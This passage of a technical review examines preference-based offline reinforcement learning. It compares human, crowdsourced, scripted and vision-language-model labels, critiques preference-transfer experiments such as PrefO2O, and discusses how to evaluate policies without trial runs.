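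Shin and colleagues found that pooled labels did better than most individuals' labels, and suggested that a larger pool gives active selection more to choose from. Their results support this explanation only in part. When queries were chosen by disagreement, the pooled labels did better than those of all six individuals. But they also did better than those of five of the six when queries were chosen at random, even though 15 random labels from a pool of 600 should be no more informative than 15 from a pool of 100. When queries were chosen by information gain, the pooled labels scored 103.6, lower than any individual's labels. Differences of a few points probably reflect chance as much as the size of the pool.

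All six participants also taught the orbit successfully, judging by the plotted paths, so the method can work for people other than its inventors. But six people are too few to estimate how often it fails. If one user in three could not teach the orbit, all six people in a group would still succeed about 9 per cent of the time. The participants had an assigned goal that everyone could see, so the study did not test how people label when they have their own priorities or are unsure what they want.

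### Expert labels and crowdsourced labels

Kim and colleagues relied more on human labels in their Preference Transformer study, using 100 or 500 per dataset for Hopper and Walker2d. Yuan and colleagues describe that data as small batches of expert feedback and report that the experts often disagreed with scripted labels. The resulting policies differed less than the labels did. Replacing scripted labels with human ones lowered Preference Transformer's average score by less than a point in AntMaze and raised it by about four points on Hopper and Walker2d. The plain-sum model did much worse with human labels on those two robots, but the drop was much smaller in Gao and colleagues' implementation.

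Human and scripted labels can disagree often and still produce policies with similar scores. The disagreements may be mainly about pairs of similar quality, which have little effect on the policy. The benchmark may also be insensitive to the reward, as was the case for several Hopper datasets in the control experiments.

Yuan and colleagues collected labels on a much larger scale. They paid about 100 crowdworkers aged 18 to 45, from many professions, none of whom had done research in reinforcement learning or robotics. The published collection covers 30 tasks. The locomotion, maze and robot-hand datasets each have 2,000 queries, and each query is a pair of clips about three to four seconds long. Watching 2,000 pairs of four-second clips side by side takes at least 2.2 hours, so collecting this many human labels is practical for a single task.

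The crowdworkers received written rules for each task and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. For video games, they also had to play for at least ten minutes. The researchers hid a few expert-labelled queries among the others and discarded work that fell below a set accuracy on them. To test these measures, experts labelled 300 clips from a simulated left turn at a junction. Crowdworkers agreed with the experts more often after seeing examples, and discarding inaccurate work raised agreement further, to 98 per cent.

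That figure measures agreement with experts, not with a script, on one driving task with unusually explicit rules. A car that reaches the finish beats one that does not, a car that crashes or leaves the road loses to one that does neither, and otherwise the car with the higher average speed wins. The workers were therefore applying the researchers' criteria more than their own. High agreement shows that ordinary people can follow such rules after a little training, but a loosely defined task may have no expert answer to check against.

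### Policies trained on crowdsourced labels

Yuan and colleagues used the labels to fit two kinds of reward model, a plain sum and a transformer like the one in Preference Transformer. They then trained policies with three offline algorithms: IQL, CQL and TD3BC, which combines value learning with imitation of the recorded actions. The table shows average scores over three runs, recalculated from the individual task scores because a few printed averages are slightly wrong.

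| Tasks and algorithm | True reward | Script, plain sum | Crowd, plain sum | Script, transformer | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, IQL | 81.6 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 69.1 |
| Walking and running, CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| Walking and running, TD3BC | 76.1 | 74.9 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| AntMaze, IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 56.1 |

With IQL, replacing scripted labels with crowd labels changed the averages by at most three points. With TD3BC, it lowered the plain-sum score by 23 points but raised the transformer's by more than 8. Whether crowd labels help or hurt thus depends on the rest of the pipeline. Results on single datasets vary even more. On Hopper medium-replay with IQL, crowd labels gave 87.1 with the plain sum and 22.7 with the transformer.

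The study has no zero-reward baseline, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed to these scores. Yuan and colleagues left out expert recordings of the video games because good imitation is enough to do well on them, but the same objection applies to their robot experiments with expert recordings or mixtures of expert and mediocre ones. On the door-opening and nail-hammering tasks with human or cloned recordings, even IQL with the true reward scored below 4, so those datasets can't be used to tell good labels from bad ones either.

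On each of five Atari video games, average scores were higher with crowd labels than with scripted ones. The difference exceeded the reported spread in two games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall, crowd labels gave 33.5 and scripted labels 3.0. In Q*bert, the scores were about 11,300 and 8,200. The researchers suggest that people notice details that a simple score doesn't reflect. In Breakout, for example, a person can see that the ball is about to get past the paddle, even if the score doesn't change in either clip.

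The driving experiments come closest to a practical application. The hand-designed reward has eight parts, including 20 points for reaching the goal, a 40-point penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every tenth of a second. The table gives success rates with IQL.

| Driving task | Hand-designed reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising on a three-lane road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
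| Turning left at a junction | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

On the left turn, crowd labels did much better than the reward the researchers had refined over several rounds. This is a good argument for comparisons, since experts can find it hard to balance eight terms even when they know what good driving looks like. A flaw in the hand-designed reward might also have contributed to the difference. As printed, it gives 4 points to a car that stops 20 metres from the goal and only 1 to a car that stops 5 metres away, though this may be a misprint.

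It is less clear that these policies improved on the recordings. For each task, 800 of the 1,000 recorded trajectories came from an agent that succeeded in 40 to 80 per cent of its runs, and the other 200 came from an expert agent that succeeded in at least 95 per cent. If the recordings are typical of both agents, between 51 and 84 per cent of the recorded runs were successful. With crowd labels, the policies succeeded in 62 to 80 per cent of runs, which is within that range. A policy that only imitated the recordings might have done about as well, but the driving results do not include such a policy.

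### Criteria that the benchmark does not measure

Using the benchmark's reward to score policies also limits what studies with human labels can show. If people prefer a steady gait to a fast one, a policy that learns this preference perfectly may receive a lower score. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list how to measure human intentions as an open question.

One experiment addresses criteria beyond the usual reward. Labellers compared clips of a simulated walker separately for speed, length of stride, preferred leg, height of the torso and resemblance to a human. A model learned to score each attribute between 0 and 1. The user sets a target score for each attribute, and in any pair of clips, the one closer to the targets counts as preferred. The program uses these generated comparisons to train a reward model that takes the targets as an additional input, so the same policy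 can serve several preferences.

During a 1,000-step run, the researchers changed the targets every 200 steps, and the walker's speed and torso height changed to match. Both are easy to measure without human judgement. Humanlike movement is the attribute that most needs human labels, but the experiment does not show whether people thought the walker moved more like a human when they asked for it. Having new people compare clips of the finished policies would test this directly.

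### Vision-language models as labellers

Labels also cost less if a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, answers the queries. In RL-VLM-F (2024), a program sends such a model images from two runs of a robot and trains a reward model on its answers. Offline archives suit this approach if they include video, because the program can request many thousands of labels without taking up anyone's time.

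*PrefO2O* compares RL-VLM-F with its own method for transferring preferences between tasks, using simulated robots. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the labeller, RL-VLM-F gave less accurate labels than the transfer method on all three benchmarks. *PrefO2O* attributes this to GPT-4o judging whether the images look plausible instead of how well the robot behaves. A few images can show whether a drawer is closed but may not show whether the arm moved smoothly or pressed too hard.

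This comparison used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the results do not show how well current models would do. Accuracy here means agreement with a script that uses the true reward, not agreement with people. The paper reports that RL-VLM-F's accuracy fell sharply when the source tasks used a different robot from the target task. This is hard to explain, because RL-VLM-F labels images of the target task and does not use the source tasks. The drop may come from a fault in the experiment or in the paper's description of it.

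Newer methods use large models in other ways. PrefCLM (2025) combines the judgements of several language models, and PRIMT (2025) combines feedback from different types of model and also generates trajectories. VOTP (2026) keeps human labels and uses a video model to extend them to similar clips of the same task. *PrefO2O* cites these methods without testing them. VOTP fits the offline problem particularly well, because people still decide what counts as good and the model only has to recognise similar behaviour. A labelling model with a systematic bias, such as favouring tidy-looking motion, would be riskier, since thousands of consistent labels would train the reward model to apply the wrong criterion with high confidence.

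### Transferring preferences from earlier tasks

*PrefO2O* reuses human labels from related tasks to learn a new task, such as pressing a button, without any human labels for that task. In the main experiments, graduate students and staff with some experience of robot manipulation labelled 100 pairs for each of two or three source tasks, such as opening a door and closing a window.

In the first stage, an encoder turns each clip into a vector. For each pair of clips, the method subtracts one vector from the other and compresses the difference into a point in a shared space. Training pushes pairs from different tasks to overlap in this space while keeping pairs with different labels apart. The idea is that people often prefer the same qualities across tasks, such as moving directly towards an object.

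In the second stage, an algorithm matches unlabelled pairs from the new task with labelled pairs from the earlier ones. It looks for a matching in which pairs that are close together in one set correspond to pairs that are close together in the other. The labels of the matched source pairs then vote on a label for the new pair. If $p$ is the share of the vote for the winning label, $D$ the error when the model reconstructs the new pair's vector difference, and $\bar D$ the average error on source pairs, the new label has the weight

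$$w = p\,e^{-D/\bar D}.$$

If the first clip gets 60 per cent of the vote and the reconstruction error is twice the average, the weight is 0.08. Unfamiliar pairs therefore have little influence on the reward model.

Swapping the two clips in every new pair should reverse every label. But if each swap only reverses the direction of the corresponding vector, the distances between pairs stay the same, and so does any matching based on distances alone. Something else then has to determine which clip in each pair is better. The high label accuracy in the experiments suggests that the method usually gets this right, but a mistake could affect a whole batch of labels at once.

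According to the abstract, the method matches or exceeds preference methods trained with real human feedback. Only one baseline, PrefFew, received human labels for the target task. It had 100 of these, plus the same source labels as the new method. PrefFew learns from many earlier tasks how to adapt quickly to a new one, and its original version used about ten thousand labels across ten tasks. The paper attributes PrefFew's poor results to the small number of source labels. These results are therefore weak evidence about the value of 100 human labels, which an ordinary reward model might have used better.

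A second preference baseline, PrefGT, is trained from scratch on scripted labels based on the true reward. Matching PrefGT is a stronger result, but the comparison involves no human labels for the target task. The new method also starts with a pretrained encoder and reward model, which can speed up learning regardless of the quality of the transferred labels. A fairer test would train the same pretrained networks on 100 human labels for the new task and compare the result with training them on transferred labels alone.

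The second stage is also online. The policy acts in a simulator throughout training and the method labels pairs from this new behaviour, so it does not solve the problem for an agent that cannot try anything out. In principle, the method could transfer labels to a fixed archive instead, as PEARL, an earlier transfer method used as another baseline, originally did. Transfer also assumes that the new task rewards the same qualities as the old ones. For example, someone who has taught a robot to take direct, quick paths may not want it to carry a full cup that way.

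### Real recordings and simulated ones

A study can use human labellers without using real recordings, so the table lists the two separately. It covers the experiments closest to practical use, including the sepsis simulation by Pace and colleagues.

| Experiment | Recordings | Labellers | Where the policy acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze pilot | Simulated robot following a planner | Six people | Simulator |
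| Crowdsourced driving | Simulated cars controlled by trained agents | Crowdworkers | Simulator |
| Sepsis treatment | Simulated patients | Script | Simulator |
| PrefO2O | Simulated robots controlled by policies of mixed quality | Students and staff, on other tasks | Simulator, then a real arm |

None of these policies learned from real recordings, which are less complete than simulated ones. A simulator provides the exact position of every object and can replay any clip from a clear angle. Hospital records may omit the reason for a treatment, and a car's cameras may not show what its driver was reacting to. If the missing information influenced both the recorded action and its outcome, a learner can wrongly attribute the outcome to the action. For example, a treatment given mainly to the sickest patients will look harmful in the records even if it helps, and better preference labels will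 not correct this.

The experiments with a physical arm in *PrefO2O* test whether a policy trained in a simulator works on a real robot. The arm stacked cubes successfully in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL succeeded in 2 and 1 trials respectively. The gap is encouraging, but 7 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 35 and 93 per cent. The paper reports no physical trials of a policy trained on human labels for the same tasks.

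Work on real robots combined human judgements with offline learning before most of these methods existed. In 2019, Serkan Cabi and colleagues published a robotics method based on "reward sketching" and batch (offline) reinforcement learning. Shin and colleagues distinguish it from their own approach because it asks people for explicit reward values instead of comparisons. It is therefore a precedent for learning a reward from human judgements of recorded behaviour, but it does not show that pairwise preferences are enough.

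Language models are the main exception to the lack of real data, because their preference datasets consist of real text that people have compared. None of the studies discussed here documents a deployed system in robotics, driving or medicine that used the same fixed archive both to learn a reward from human comparisons and to learn a policy.

### Evaluation without trial runs

In the experiments above, researchers could run the finished policy in a simulator and score it with a known reward. Someone with only an archive of recorded behaviour has no simulator or known reward. The learned reward cannot replace the known one, because a policy that exploits errors in the learned reward will still score highly, as the feeding robot did in the experiments of Tien and colleagues.

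Some checks need only the archive and more labels. Researchers can exclude entire recording sessions and some of the labellers from training, then test whether the reward model predicts the excluded labellers' preferences. The test pairs should concentrate on behaviour that the new policy favours, since the model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about that behaviour. Researchers can also measure how often the policy chooses actions that have few similar examples in the archive, and compare its choices with those of a policy trained with every reward set to zero. If the two policies nearly always choose the same action, the labels have had little effect.

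These checks do not show what would happen if the policy were in control. A learned model of the environment can generate complete runs for people to compare with recorded behaviour, but the model is least reliable where the policy departs from that behaviour. Estimates based on the recorded returns need the probabilities of the recorded actions, which are unknown here. Several estimates that rest on different assumptions are therefore useful, and large disagreements between them are a reason not to proceed.

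The policy can also propose actions while a person or an existing controller stays in charge. Experts can then review the cases where the two disagree, and no one has to carry out a risky proposal. This tests individual decisions in situations that the existing controller reaches, but not how the policy would recover from its own mistakes, because they are never carried out.

To be confident that a policy rarely fails, one must eventually run it, and recordings of some other policy cannot replace those runs. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of runs takes about 300 independent runs without a failure. An offline method can postpone these runs until there is good reason to expect success, and can make the first ones safer by limiting speed, force or dose.
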